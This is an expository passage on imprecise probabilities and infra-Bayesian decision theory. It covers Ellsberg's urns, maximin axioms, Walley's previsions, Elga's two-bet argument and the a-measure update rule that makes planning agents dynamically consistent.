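A coin that Omega can't predict would be better still. If Bob says yes on heads and no on tails, he is right half the time whichever question Omega asks, and he averages $0.05 a round. But he sees no reason to toss it, because he calculates that a planned yes is also worth $0.05. Ingrid does have a reason, because her lower expectation is $0.05 for tossing the coin and 0 for declining. So under the maximin rule, she declines only if Omega can foresee the coin too, or if she has no coin.

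The example is therefore weaker than its name suggests, since a sensible Bayesian can escape this Omega. Ingrid is protected from the first round onward without having to guess how Omega chooses, because someone gave her a credal set wide enough to include hostile choices. If the questioner is an honest quizmaster who picks at random, she gives up $0.05 a round.

### Ellsberg's urns

Economists, statisticians and philosophers were using sets of probabilities long before Kosoy started work on infra-Bayesianism. Kosoy told AXRP of having heard only vaguely of the general idea at that point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* begins its history with John Maynard Keynes, who argued in 1921 that some probabilities have no numerical value and that people can't always rank them.

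In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a pair of preferences that no single probability can explain. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Another holds 100 balls, each red or black, in an unknown proportion. A ticket pays $100 if a ball drawn from a given urn has a given colour. Many people prefer a ticket on the known urn, whether the colour is red or black. If p is the probability of red from the unknown urn, preferring the known urn for red requires p < 0.5, and preferring it for black requires 1 − p < 0.5, which means p > 0.5.

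The preferences make sense with a credal set. If p could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, a ticket on either colour from the unknown urn has a lower (worst-case) expectation of $30, compared with $50 for the known urn.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) discusses Ellsberg's version with a single urn of 90 marbles, 30 red and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. People often prefer a bet on red to a bet on blue, but prefer a bet on "blue or yellow" to one on "red or yellow", so adding yellow to both bets reverses their preference. The lower expectations of a ticket that pays 1 follow the same pattern. They are 1/3 for red and 0 for blue, but 2/3 for "blue or yellow" and 1/3 for "red or yellow". Experimenters have repeatedly found such preferences, although some experiments suggest that they are less common than people used to think.

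The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) think people who make these choices are applying a rule of thumb from ordinary life, where someone who offers a bet probably has an advantage. A game-theoretic model with precise probabilities can then produce Ellsberg's pattern, so the choices don't have to come from imprecise beliefs. On this view, people treat the experimenter a little like Omega, and if they are making a mistake, it is suspecting that the urn is rigged when it isn't.

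### Axioms for maximin

Ellsberg's examples show only that a credal set can fit some choices. In *Maxmin expected utility* (1989), Gilboa and Schmeidler worked out exactly which patterns of choice amount to following the maximin rule.

Under the independence axiom of expected utility theory, if someone prefers option f to option g, mixing each with the same third option h, in the same proportions, shouldn't change the preference. Suppose that tickets pay 1 and that p is again between 0.3 and 0.7. Let f be a ticket on red from the known urn, worth 0.5, and g a ticket on red from the unknown urn, worth 0.3. Let h be a ticket on black from the unknown urn. Half of f plus half of h is worth 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.4. But half of g plus half of h has an expected value of 0.5 under every distribution in the set, since one of the colours must come up. The preference has reversed because h hedges g but not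 f.

Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore require independence only when h is constant, meaning that it pays the same whatever happens and so can't hedge anything. They add an axiom of uncertainty aversion: if someone is indifferent between f and g, a mixture of the two must be at least as good as either. Mixing tickets on red and black from the unknown urn is an example, and so, in effect, is Ingrid's coin.

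The other axioms are more conventional. The person can rank any two options, and the rankings are transitive. Small changes in the proportions of a mixture don't cause sudden jumps in preference. An option that is at least as good in every possible state of the world is at least as good overall. Together these axioms hold if and only if there are a utility function u and a closed convex set C of probability distributions such that

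f is at least as good as g exactly when min over P in C of E_P[u(f)] ≥ min over P in C of E_P[u(g)].

If the person isn't indifferent between all options, the choices determine C uniquely.

To prove this, Gilboa and Schmeidler show that the axioms give every option a value, and that the value of a sum of two payoffs is at least the sum of their values. A separation theorem, like the one behind Kosoy's betting market, then supplies a distribution for each payoff. Under this distribution, the expected payoff equals the payoff's value, and the expectation of every other payoff is at least that other payoff's value. These distributions make up the set C.

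Someone who rejects maximin must therefore reject at least one of the axioms. But C comes from the person's choices and need not match the evidence. Someone with good reason to suspect an urn could have the same C as someone who merely dislikes unfamiliar urns.

### Prices for buying and prices for selling

Peter Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) defines the lower prevision of a gamble as the highest price that someone will pay for it, and the upper prevision as the lowest price at which they will sell it. "Prevision" is an old word for an expected value. For a ticket on the coin whose bias is between 0.4 and 0.6, these prices are 0.40 and 0.60, so at 0.50 the person will neither buy nor sell.

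Walley requires buying prices to be coherent. Writing L(f) for the lower prevision of a gamble f, the conditions are

L(f) ≥ the smallest possible payoff of f,
L(cf) = c L(f) for every positive number c,
L(f + g) ≥ L(f) + L(g).

Prices that satisfy these conditions are the lower expectations of some credal set, so Walley's theory and the maximin theory use the same mathematics. Coherent prices also protect against a true Dutch book. Someone who buys both the heads ticket and the tails ticket for 0.40 each is certain to profit.

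A Bayesian with precise probabilities has the same buying and selling price for a bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if one side of a bet has an expected value of e, the other has −e, so such a Bayesian always finds at least one side acceptable. People who think that truly suspending judgment means declining both sides of a bet regard this as a defect.

Walley's prices do not always determine which option to choose, whereas the maximin rule ranks all options. Under a rule called maximality, a person prefers one option to another only if its expected value is higher under every distribution in the set, and may choose any option that no available alternative beats in this way. Given a choice between the ticket on heads and a sure 0.45, a person following maximality may take either, while a maximin agent takes the 0.45.

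### Too cautious, and too dependent on the extremes

Now let that person choose between a ticket on heads, a ticket on tails and a sure 0.45. The tickets each have a lower expectation of 0.40, so the maximin rule selects the 0.45. Yet for every bias in the set, at least one of the tickets is worth 0.50 or more. The maximin choice is best under none of the distributions that the person considers possible. (Tossing a separate fair coin to pick a ticket would be worth 0.50, so the problem disappears if that is allowed.)

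A wider set makes the agent even more cautious. If an urn could contain any proportion of red balls, a maximin agent wouldn't pay even a cent for a ticket that pays $100 if a red ball is drawn. Kosoy accepts that the rule is pessimistic and says that the agent in effect imagines itself playing a zero-sum game, in which the opponent's gain is the agent's loss. This is the right way to play a real zero-sum game, but it can waste opportunities when the environment isn't adversarial. A later example, a bandit with a hidden trap, quantifies the waste.

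Infra-Bayesianism can soften the pessimism by putting a prior over several credal sets. As Kosoy explained to AXRP, the agent then takes the worst case within each hypothesis and averages these worst cases using the prior. Suppose Ingrid gives probability w to the hypothesis that Omega may choose questions in any way at all, and 1 − w to the hypothesis that it picks at random. A planned answer is then worth

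(1 − w) × 0.05 − w × 0.475,

which is positive if w is less than about 9.5%. Bob's threshold was the same. If w is 5%, Ingrid bets too, and loses to a hostile Omega until she learns better. Her advantage over Bob is that she doesn't need to describe Omega's method, only to leave it open.

The maximin rule is also sensitive to which distributions belong to the set. If the coin's bias is between 0.4 and 0.6, a maximin agent will pay 0.35 for a ticket that pays 1 on heads. Adding a bias of 0.3 to the set lowers the ticket's value to 0.30, and the agent refuses. A Bayesian who valued the ticket at 0.50 and moved 1% of the prior to a bias of 0.3 would still value it at 0.498. Someone therefore has to decide which distributions to include, often with no better grounds than a Bayesian has for choosing a prior. This seems to me the most serious practical objection to the rule.

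### Two bets that can't lose together

Philosophers also object that people with imprecise beliefs will turn down a sure gain. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, imagines someone whose probability for rain tomorrow is the interval from 10% to 80%. This person knows in advance that they will be offered two bets, one right after the other. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't.

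| | Expected value if rain is 10% likely | Expected value if rain is 80% likely | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A alone | $12.50 | −$5 | −$5 |
| Bet B alone | −$7.50 | $10 | −$7.50 |
| Both | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Refusing both bets is worse than accepting both, whether or not it rains. Elga's main premise is that a perfectly rational person who cares only about money will accept at least one. Anyone who assigns a precise probability to rain will accept at least one, because bet A looks good if that probability is below 60% and bet B looks good if it is above 40%.

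Elga then argues that no rule for imprecise beliefs gives the right result for the right reason. Permissive rules, including Walley's, treat each bet as optional, so they allow a person to refuse both. A stricter rule is to bet as if the probability were the midpoint of the interval, 45%. But a person following that rule would value a ticket paying $100 if it rains at exactly $45, which is the kind of precision the interval was supposed to avoid.

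Another proposal is that refusing bet A narrows the person's beliefs to between 60% and 80%, so that bet B becomes attractive. By the same reasoning, putting on a raincoat would make someone more confident of rain, although doing so is no evidence about the weather. The person might instead keep the same beliefs but plan to accept bet B after refusing bet A. Elga objects that bet B has the same consequences whether or not bet A came first, so a person who cares only about money has no reason to treat the two situations differently.

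Two years later, in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) conceded that the maximin rule escapes the argument. A person who thinks ahead can work out what they would do about bet B. If they had accepted bet A, they would accept bet B, because accepting guarantees $5 while refusing leaves a lower expectation of −$5. If they had refused bet A, they would refuse bet B, which alone has a lower expectation of −$7.50. Accepting bet A therefore leads to a sure $5 and refusing it leads to nothing, so they accept both bets. Elga's objection about plans does not apply here, because bet B really does have different consequences for someone who already holds bet A.

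Elga credits Teddy Seidenfeld, Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich with the correction, and notes that a maximin agent will still sometimes pay to avoid relevant information. This happens because of how credal sets change with evidence, which the next case examines.

Other replies defend a wider range of rules. Chandler (2014), in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp*, also found that a suitable rule for imprecise beliefs forbids refusing both bets. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga assumes too much about rational sequences of choices, and that a rule can legitimately permit refusing both. But Bradley, in *A counterexample to three imprecise decision theories*, showed that Ellsberg-style caution is hard to justify under the rules discussed by Sarah Moss, Susanna Rinard and Rohan Sud when choices are made in sequence.

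Even if imprecise beliefs had no good decision rule, that wouldn't prove that beliefs ought to be precise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares imprecise beliefs to goods that are hard to rank, such as two very different careers. Sequences of choices between such goods can also go wrong, but few people conclude that every pair of goods must have an exact exchange rate. Elga's concession matters more for infra-Bayesianism, which uses maximin.

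### Whether to act on a best guess

In a recent debate about decisions based on very thin evidence, DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *Should you go with your best guess?* that people should not always act on their best guess. One example is whether pausing AI development would lower or raise the risk of a catastrophe for humanity. A pause might give safety research time to catch up, or it might hand the lead to less careful developers. A person could study the arguments at length and still find any exact probability arbitrary.

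DiGiovanni represents such a person's beliefs with a set of distributions. Suppose the probabilities they give to a pause lowering the risk range from 0.3 to 0.7, and a little new evidence that it does raises each probability by 0.01. The set still includes probabilities on both sides of 0.5, so the person still has no verdict. Someone who started at exactly 0.5 would now favour the pause. DiGiovanni concludes from this difference that suspending judgment isn't the same as thinking two possibilities are equally likely.

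One objection to using a range of probabilities is that a person usually finds some numbers in the range more plausible than others, so not averaging them throws information away. DiGiovanni answers that the weights for the average are often just as arbitrary as a single probability. DiGiovanni admits that the ends of the range are arbitrary too, but a range is less arbitrary than a single number. *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, by Clifton, gives the example of a friend who puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 0.50496847. If nobody should be that exact, we still have to decide how imprecise to be.

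Another objection is that skilled forecasters who give precise probabilities for political events do better than chance, which suggests that precise guesses contain real information. DiGiovanni replies that this record is little evidence of how well anyone can forecast the distant future, where nobody has a record. The reply is fair, but it limits the case for imprecision to questions unlike those on which forecasters have succeeded.

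The hardest objection is that maximality permits too much. Andreas Mogensen has argued that, once someone counts every long-term effect, maximality may not favour a charity that prevents malaria over one that grants wishes to sick children. Saving lives changes population growth, which affects the economy, animals and perhaps the survival of civilization, and the expected total effect is negative under some plausible probability distributions. DiGiovanni attributes the problem to the attempt to weigh all these effects, not to the rule. The rule works well enough for everyday aims, since no plausible distribution makes walking into traffic blindfolded the safer choice. Where it leaves several options open, a person can choose on other moral grounds.

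After DiGiovanni extended the argument to consequences that nobody has thought of, Grilo (2026), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, revived Elga's case against imprecise beliefs. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report that an essay competition on the subject drew 76 entries and that Elliott Thornley won first prize. Thornley accepts imprecise beliefs but proposes to rule out any action that isn't best under any distribution in the set, and to choose one that is uniquely best under at least one distribution. In the example with two tickets and a sure 0.45, this excludes the 0.45, which maximality permits and maximin selects. One judge wrote in *Results* that the argument was "really neat" but not yet enough to change the judge's mind.

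DiGiovanni separates this view from infra-Bayesianism, which uses credal sets because the environment is too complex to describe. DiGiovanni's case rests on what the evidence supports, and would apply even to someone with unlimited computing power. The two views also differ on what to do when the best option depends on which distribution is used. DiGiovanni's reasoner can leave the comparison open and look for another reason to choose, while an infra-Bayesian agent takes the option with the best worst case.

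## Two possible games after one coin flip, and how a set of beliefs should be updated

An agent can use the maximin rule to choose a plan before any evidence arrives. A Bayesian does not need to remember such a plan, because conditioning on the evidence and then picking the best action leads to the same choices. Diffractor gives a small example in which an agent with a credal set departs from its plan when it updates in the analogous way, by conditioning every distribution in the set and applying the maximin rule to the results.

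The agent sees the result of a fair coin toss, then says "heads" or "tails" and receives a payment. It is playing one of two games and has no grounds for assigning a probability to either. In COPY, the payment is 1 if the answer matches the coin and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, if the coin lands heads, the payment is 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". If the coin lands tails, the payment is 0.5 whatever the agent says.

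There are four plans, with these expected payments:

| Plan | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Match the coin | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always say "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Say the opposite of the coin | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

The maximin rule selects "always say tails". The full credal set also contains mixtures of the two games, but a mixture is never worse than both of them. An agent that could randomize would do better. It could guarantee 0.625 by saying "heads" a quarter of the time when the coin lands heads, and "tails" otherwise. Diffractor leaves such plans out because an agent can't always count on a source of randomness that its environment can't read or tamper with.

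### Conditioning each game separately

Now the coin lands heads. This was equally likely in both games, so it favours neither. In COPY, saying "heads" now pays 1 and saying "tails" pays 0, while in REVERSE HEADS the payoffs are swapped. Each answer has a lower expectation of 0, so the agent is indifferent. Before the flip, though, the two answers were not equally good, because saying "tails" after heads was part of a plan that guaranteed 0.5, and switching to "heads" cuts the guarantee to 0.25.

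A small change to the payoffs turns the agent's indifference into a reversal. Suppose that in REVERSE HEADS, saying "heads" when the coin lands heads pays 0.1 instead of 0. Matching the coin now guarantees 0.3, which is still less than 0.5, so the best plan doesn't change. But once the coin has landed heads, saying "heads" has a lower expectation of 0.1, while saying "tails" has a lower expectation of 0. The agent therefore abandons its plan, as it could have predicted before the flip.

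An agent is dynamically consistent if the plan it chose in advance still looks best after the evidence arrives. This agent isn't, because conditioning on heads discards the tails branch, where saying "tails" earns 1 in COPY but only 0.5 in REVERSE HEADS. The higher reward in COPY lets the agent do badly on the heads branch of that game without lowering its guarantee.

### Keeping the weight and the value

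The repair is to keep two extra numbers for each game. One is the probability that the game gave to what happened, which is 0.5 in both. The other is the expected value that the agent's plan secured on the branch that didn't happen. Since the plan was to say "tails" if the coin landed tails, this is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in COPY and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. After heads, the agent calculates:

| Answer after heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
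|---|---|---|---|
| "heads" | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails" | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

The worst cases are the same as in advance, so the agent says "tails".

The weights matter more when some evidence is much more likely under one distribution than another. Suppose the agent observes something that had probability 0.5 under distribution A and 0.01 under distribution B. It then chooses between option x, which pays 0.9 under A and 0.2 under B, and option y, which pays 0.3 under A and 0.5 under B. If the agent conditions each distribution separately, the lower expectation is 0.2 for x and 0.3 for y. The agent picks y to avoid the payoff of 0.2 under B, even though the evidence was fifty times less likely under B than under A.

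Multiplying the payoffs by the weights alone doesn't help. Under B they shrink to 0.002 and 0.005, so B looks even worse than A and is still the worst case for both actions. But if the agent would have earned 0.5 had the observation gone the other way, that outcome adds 0.25 to its expected payoff under A and 0.495 under B. With these amounts added, x is worth 0.7 under A and 0.497 under B, while y is worth 0.4 and 0.5. The worst cases are now 0.497 for x and 0.4 for y, so the agent picks x, as it would have planned to do before the observation.

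### The rule in symbols

An affine measure, or a-measure, packages these numbers as a pair (λμ, b). Here μ is a probability distribution over histories, meaning complete courses of events, λ is its weight, and b is a constant of zero or more. The a-measure gives a payoff f the value

λ E_μ[f] + b.

An ordinary distribution is the case λ = 1, b = 0. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, write the first step of the update as

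(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)g)).

The symbol L stands for the observation. It equals 1 on histories that agree with what the agent saw and 0 on all others, so μL is μ with the ruled-out histories deleted. The function g gives the payoff the agent would have received on the deleted histories by following its plan there. If μ(…) denotes an expected value under μ, then λμ((1 − L)g) is the value those histories contributed, and the rule moves it into the constant.

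After heads, COPY becomes an a-measure with weight 0.5 and constant 0.5, and REVERSE HEADS one with weight 0.5 and constant 0.25. (Strictly, a game determines a distribution over histories only once the agent's plan is fixed, so the theory has a set of a-measures for every plan.)

The second step is renormalization, which puts values back on a scale where a payoff of 0 everywhere is worth 0 and a payoff of 1 everywhere is worth 1. In the example, a payoff of 0 on the heads branch is currently worth 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, so its worst case is 0.25. A payoff of 1 is worth 1 and 0.75, with a worst case of 0.75. The agent subtracts 0.25 from both constants and then divides everything by 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5:

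| | Before | After subtracting | After dividing |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPY | weight 0.5, constant 0.5 | weight 0.5, constant 0.25 | weight 1, constant 0.5 |
| REVERSE HEADS | weight 0.5, constant 0.25 | weight 0.5, constant 0 | weight 1, constant 0 |

Saying "heads" is now worth 1.5 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, so its worst case is 0. Saying "tails" is worth 0.5 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS, so its worst case is 0.5. These are the old worst-case values, 0.25 and 0.5, converted to the new scale, so "tails" still ranks higher.

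With a single distribution μ, the procedure reduces to Bayes' rule. The first step gives (μL, μ((1 − L)g)). A payoff of 0 is then worth exactly the constant, so subtracting removes it altogether. The divisor is the probability of the observation, μ(L), and the result is

(μL / μ(L), 0),

which is μ conditioned on L. The function g has disappeared. A Bayesian can ignore the branches that didn't happen because they add the same amount to every option. With two or more distributions they can add different amounts under each, as they do in COPY and REVERSE HEADS, and no single subtraction removes them all.

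Renormalization fails if payoffs of 0 and 1 on the observed branch give the same worst case, because the divisor is then zero. Bayesian conditioning has the same problem when an event has probability zero.

### Infradistributions

An infradistribution is a set H of a-measures that values each payoff by its worst member:

E_H[f] = inf over (λμ, b) in H of ( λ E_μ[f] + b ),

where f is any continuous payoff function with values between 0 and 1, and "inf" is the lowest value that the members reach or approach. The set must also satisfy several conditions. It can't be empty, it must be normalized in the way just described, and its values mustn't jump when a payoff changes slightly. It must be closed and convex, and it must contain everything that lies above its members, meaning whatever one can add without lowering the value of any payoff.

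Two different sets of a-measures can give the same value for each payoff, and an agent would behave identically with either. These last conditions make such sets identical by adding every member that changes none of the values. To include all such members, Appel and Kosoy even admit ones that give some outcomes negative weight, provided that the constant is large enough to keep every value at zero or above. These never affect a decision, because the members at the bottom of the set determine its values, and those must be ordinary a-measures.

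A credal set corresponds to an infradistribution in which all the members at the bottom have weight 1 and constant 0. Updating it usually produces a more general infradistribution. COPY and REVERSE HEADS both started with a constant of 0, but the update raised COPY's constant to 0.5 and left REVERSE HEADS's at 0, which is why credal sets alone weren't enough.

There is a second way to describe an infradistribution, which is simply to list the value h(f) that it gives to every payoff f. Appel and Kosoy proved that a list of values comes from an infradistribution exactly when it changes smoothly enough (in technical terms, when h is uniformly continuous) and satisfies

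h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1,
h(f) ≥ h(f′) whenever f pays at least as much as f′ in every outcome,
h(qf + (1 − q)f′) ≥ q h(f) + (1 − q) h(f′) for every q between 0 and 1.

The last condition, concavity, allows payoffs to hedge each other, as the tickets on heads and tails do for the coin with a bias between 0.4 and 0.6. If the third line always holds with equality, h is the expected value under an ordinary probability distribution, so an infradistribution differs from a distribution only in allowing the inequality to be strict. The values of h determine the set, which consists of every pair whose value for each payoff f is at least h(f). This correspondence is an instance of Legendre–Fenchel duality, a standard tool for translating between convex sets and concave or convex functions.

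In terms of h, the complete update, including renormalization, is

h(f | L) = [ h(Lf + (1 − L)g) − h((1 − L)g) ] / [ h(L + (1 − L)g) − h((1 − L)g) ].

The payoff f appears only in the first term, which is the advance value of receiving f on the observed branch and g everywhere else. The other terms only shift and rescale that value. The agent therefore ranks its options after the evidence in the same order as it ranked the corresponding plans beforehand, which makes it dynamically consistent. To use the formula, the agent must supply a g that correctly describes what it would have done and received on the other branches.

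Updating twice with the same g gives the same result as updating once on both pieces of evidence together. Aryal and colleagues note that the first step of the update maps straight lines to straight lines, so it never creates new corners in a set. A program therefore needs to store and update only the corners.

### How such an agent learns

The agent learned nothing about which game it was playing from the coin landing heads, because heads was equally likely in both. When the evidence was more likely under some members of a set than others, as it was with A and B, the update reduces the influence of those that gave it a low probability. Evidence also moves weight among the hypotheses in the agent's prior, each of which has its own set.

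Appel and Kosoy proved a counterpart of Bayes' rule for this. The agent updates each hypothesis separately and multiplies its prior by

E[L + (1 − L)g] − E[(1 − L)g],

where E is the lower expectation under that hypothesis, and then rescales the products so that they sum to one. The factor is the difference between the value of getting 1 on the observed branch and the value of getting 0 there, with g on the other branches in both cases. For a hypothesis that is a single distribution, it is the probability of the evidence.

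An agent gives equal prior probability to two hypotheses, that a coin's chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6 and that it is between 0.1 and 0.2. The coin lands heads, and the agent multiplies each prior by a factor and renormalizes. If it would have received nothing on tails, the factors are the lowest chances of heads, 0.4 and 0.1, and the probability of the first hypothesis rises to 0.8. If it would have received 1 on tails, the factors are the highest chances, 0.6 and 0.2, and that probability rises only to 0.75. The size of the update therefore depends on what the agent would have received on tails.

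The prior also keeps the worst case from dominating the choice. Under the hypothesis that an unstoppable meteor is about to hit, every action leads to the same disaster, so the hypothesis adds the same amount to the value of every option and doesn't affect the choice, however bad the disaster is.

### Evidence that makes beliefs vaguer

Conditioning each distribution separately has another odd consequence, called dilation, which Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman studied in 1993. An urn contains red and black balls, and between 30% and 70% of them are red. Someone draws a ball and tosses a fair coin, and shows the agent neither. The agent holds a ticket that pays 1 if the coin landed heads, and may swap it for a guaranteed 0.45. The ticket has an expected value of 0.5 under every distribution in the set, so the agent keeps it.

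Now suppose that an assistant first announces whether the coin and the ball "match", where heads goes with red and tails with black. If p is the proportion of red balls, the probability of a match is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5, whatever p is. The probability of heads is p given a match and 1 − p given no match. Either way, the agent's probability for heads widens from 0.5 to the interval [0.3, 0.7]. The ticket's lower expectation falls to 0.3, so the agent swaps the ticket for 0.45.

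The agent can foresee that it will make this swap whichever announcement it hears, so it would give up as much as 0.05 to keep the assistant quiet. This is how a maximin agent can accept a loss to avoid information, as Elga noted.

With the infra-Bayesian update, the announcement does no harm. Suppose the agent hears "match" and had planned to keep the ticket if there was no match, which contributes 0.5(1 − p) to its expected payoff. Including that amount, keeping the ticket now is worth 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5 for every p. Swapping is worth 0.5 × 0.45 + 0.5(1 − p), which falls to 0.375 when p is 0.7, so the agent keeps the ticket.

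If the agent had instead planned to swap after "no match", keeping the ticket after "match" would be worth as little as 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.225 = 0.375. Swapping would be worth 0.45, so the agent would swap. The update makes the agent choose an action that fits its plan for the other branch, whether or not that plan was good. The agent has to compare whole plans to find that keeping the ticket on both branches is best.

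### Restricting the sets instead

The solution Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed in 2003 still conditions each distribution, but allows only sets for which this causes no inconsistency. They call such sets rectangular. A rectangular set contains every distribution that combines one member's probabilities for the possible observations with any members' forecasts after each observation, even if the forecasts for different observations come from different members. The worst case on one branch then doesn't constrain the worst case on another, so the agent can work out its best action on each branch separately and never regret the resulting plan.

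Many sets aren't rectangular, and enlarging them until they are can destroy information. The set containing COPY and REVERSE HEADS becomes rectangular when two hybrid games are added. One follows COPY if the coin lands heads and REVERSE HEADS if it lands tails, and the other does the opposite. Always saying "tails" earns only 0.25 in the first hybrid, which halves what that plan guarantees and leaves it guaranteeing no more than matching the coin does. The agent's indifference after heads is now consistent with its plan, but only because the plan's guarantee has fallen.

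The problem is clearer with the coin and the urn. In the enlarged set, heads can have probability 0.3 both after a match and after no match, and its overall probability is then 0.3. The agent would have to give up its knowledge that the coin is fair.

### An urn with 120 balls

Economists were working on this problem long before infra-Bayesianism. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, illustrate it with a version of Ellsberg's single urn. The urn holds 120 balls, 40 black and 80 red or yellow in an unknown proportion. The agent's credal set contains every probability of red from 1/4 to 5/12, corresponding to 30 to 50 red balls. One ball is drawn, and the agent learns whether it is yellow. If it isn't, the agent bets on black or red, and a correct bet pays 1.

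The two versions of the game differ only in whether a yellow ball pays 0 or 1. If yellow pays 0, planning to bet on black guarantees an expected payoff of 1/3, while planning to bet on red guarantees only 1/4. If yellow pays 1, planning to bet on red wins whenever the ball is red or yellow, which has probability exactly 2/3, while planning to bet on black guarantees only 7/12. The agent should therefore bet on black in the first version and on red in the second. But once it learns that the ball isn't yellow, its remaining choices are the same in both versions, so any rule that considers only what can still happen must choose the same bet in both.

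The best-known rules all fail this test. Conditioning every distribution leaves black with a probability between 4/9 and 4/7, so the lower expectation is 0.44 for a bet on black and 0.43 for a bet on red. The agent therefore bets on black in both versions, which contradicts its plan in the second. Maximum-likelihood updating keeps only the distributions that gave the evidence the highest probability. Here that is the distribution with 50 red balls, so the agent bets on red in both versions, which contradicts its plan in the first.

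Hanany and Klibanoff instead condition only some of the distributions in the set, and the choice the agent faces determines which ones. In the first version, the agent can keep the distributions that make black at least as likely as red, and in the second, those that make red at least as likely as black. They also show that this dependence is unavoidable. When they add a third option that pays 19/36 on any ball that isn't yellow, the agent's best plans stay the same, but no updated beliefs fit both versions any longer.

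The infra-Bayesian update passes the test without discarding any distributions by hand. If yellow pays 0, the constants don't change, and black has the higher worst-case value, 1/3 to red's 1/4. If yellow pays 1, each distribution's probability of yellow becomes its constant, and red has the higher worst-case value, 2/3 to black's 7/12.

### The rule of 1993

Gilboa and Schmeidler, whose axioms for maximin came up in the previous case, published essentially the same rule in *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (1993), using preferences instead of a-measures. Their rule fixes some option h for the branches that didn't happen. After the evidence, the agent prefers f to f′ if, in advance, it preferred "f on the observed branch and h elsewhere" to "f′ on the observed branch and h elsewhere". The infra-Bayesian formula gives the same ranking when g is the payoff of h. Kosoy acknowledges the equivalence,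 and says the main novelty of infra-Bayesianism is combining sets of probabilities with the theory of learning through repeated action. Kosoy has also said that good learning algorithms may matter more in practice than an elegant update rule.

Gilboa and Schmeidler were especially interested in setting h to the best possible prize, which gives maximum-likelihood updating. As Pires (2002) explains in *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, this suits a pessimist, who is disappointed by whatever happens because something wonderful would have happened otherwise. But a fixed h doesn't always give dynamic consistency. When the best prize replaces the real payoffs on tails, COPY and REVERSE HEADS both get a constant of 0.5, and the agent is again indifferent after heads.

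Pires defends conditioning every distribution, arguing that a cautious person shouldn't discard a distribution unless they are sure it is false, even if it made the evidence very unlikely. Pires derives the rule from axioms, the most important of which is a limited form of consistency. If f is exactly as good as a sure amount y once the evidence is in, then in advance "f if that evidence arrives, y if it doesn't" must be exactly as good as y. The axiom is reasonable, but it covers only plans that pay y if the evidence doesn't arrive, and the plans that cause problems in the urn game, COPY and REVERSE HEADS don't have that form.

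Conditioning every distribution and maximum-likelihood updating also behave badly when the agent starts in complete ignorance. Suppose an agent knows only that a coin has a fixed bias, meaning a probability of heads, somewhere between 0 and 1. If it conditions every distribution, then even after a thousand tosses that include both heads and tails, it still puts the probability of heads on the next toss anywhere between 0 and 1, because the tosses rule out only the two extreme biases. If it uses maximum likelihood, it concludes after a single head that the coin always lands heads. Hill (2021) proposed a rule that includes both methods as special cases and is meant to avoid these failures. The infra-Bayesian update instead weights each bias by the probability of the observed tosses under that bias.

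### Beliefs that depend on what one wants

The main objection to the infra-Bayesian update is that it mixes up belief with desire. An agent's beliefs about a coin should depend on the evidence about the coin, not on what it hopes to win or what it would have been paid if something else had happened. Economists use the term consequentialism for the principle that payoffs on ruled-out branches shouldn't matter, and Pires requires it of conditional preferences, as do Gilboa and Schmeidler.

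Two agents can start with the same beliefs about the coin and the urn, both hear "match", and still end up with different beliefs if they had different plans for "no match". In this example, one had planned to keep the ticket if there was no match, and the other had planned to swap it. After renormalization, the agent that had planned to swap has the range from 0.3 to 0.7 for the probability of heads. For the agent that had planned to keep, the member with p = 0.7 has a constant of 0 and gives the lowest value for every payoff between 0 and 1, so this agent acts exactly as if heads had a probability of 0.7.

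In a one-off game, the plan may also seem irrelevant. The coin has landed heads, so the agent will never receive the 0.5 credited to the tails branch of COPY. It may seem to have no reason to defer to its earlier self, who didn't know how the coin would land.

Kosoy replies that one could ask a Bayesian the same question. Priors are subjective, so nothing obviously forces a person's present beliefs to follow from their past beliefs by Bayes' rule. Bayes' rule keeps the later self's choices in agreement with the earlier self's plans, and the infra-Bayesian update does the same when beliefs form a set. Hanany and Klibanoff likewise call this agreement, known as dynamic consistency, the primary justification for Bayesian updating. It also matters for learning algorithms because theorists measure regret from the starting point, before any evidence has come in, so an algorithm that departs from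 its original plan may lose the guarantee proved for it. Kosoy allows for exceptions where the earlier self has reason to trust the later one's reasoning more than its own, for instance after the later self has run a long calculation.

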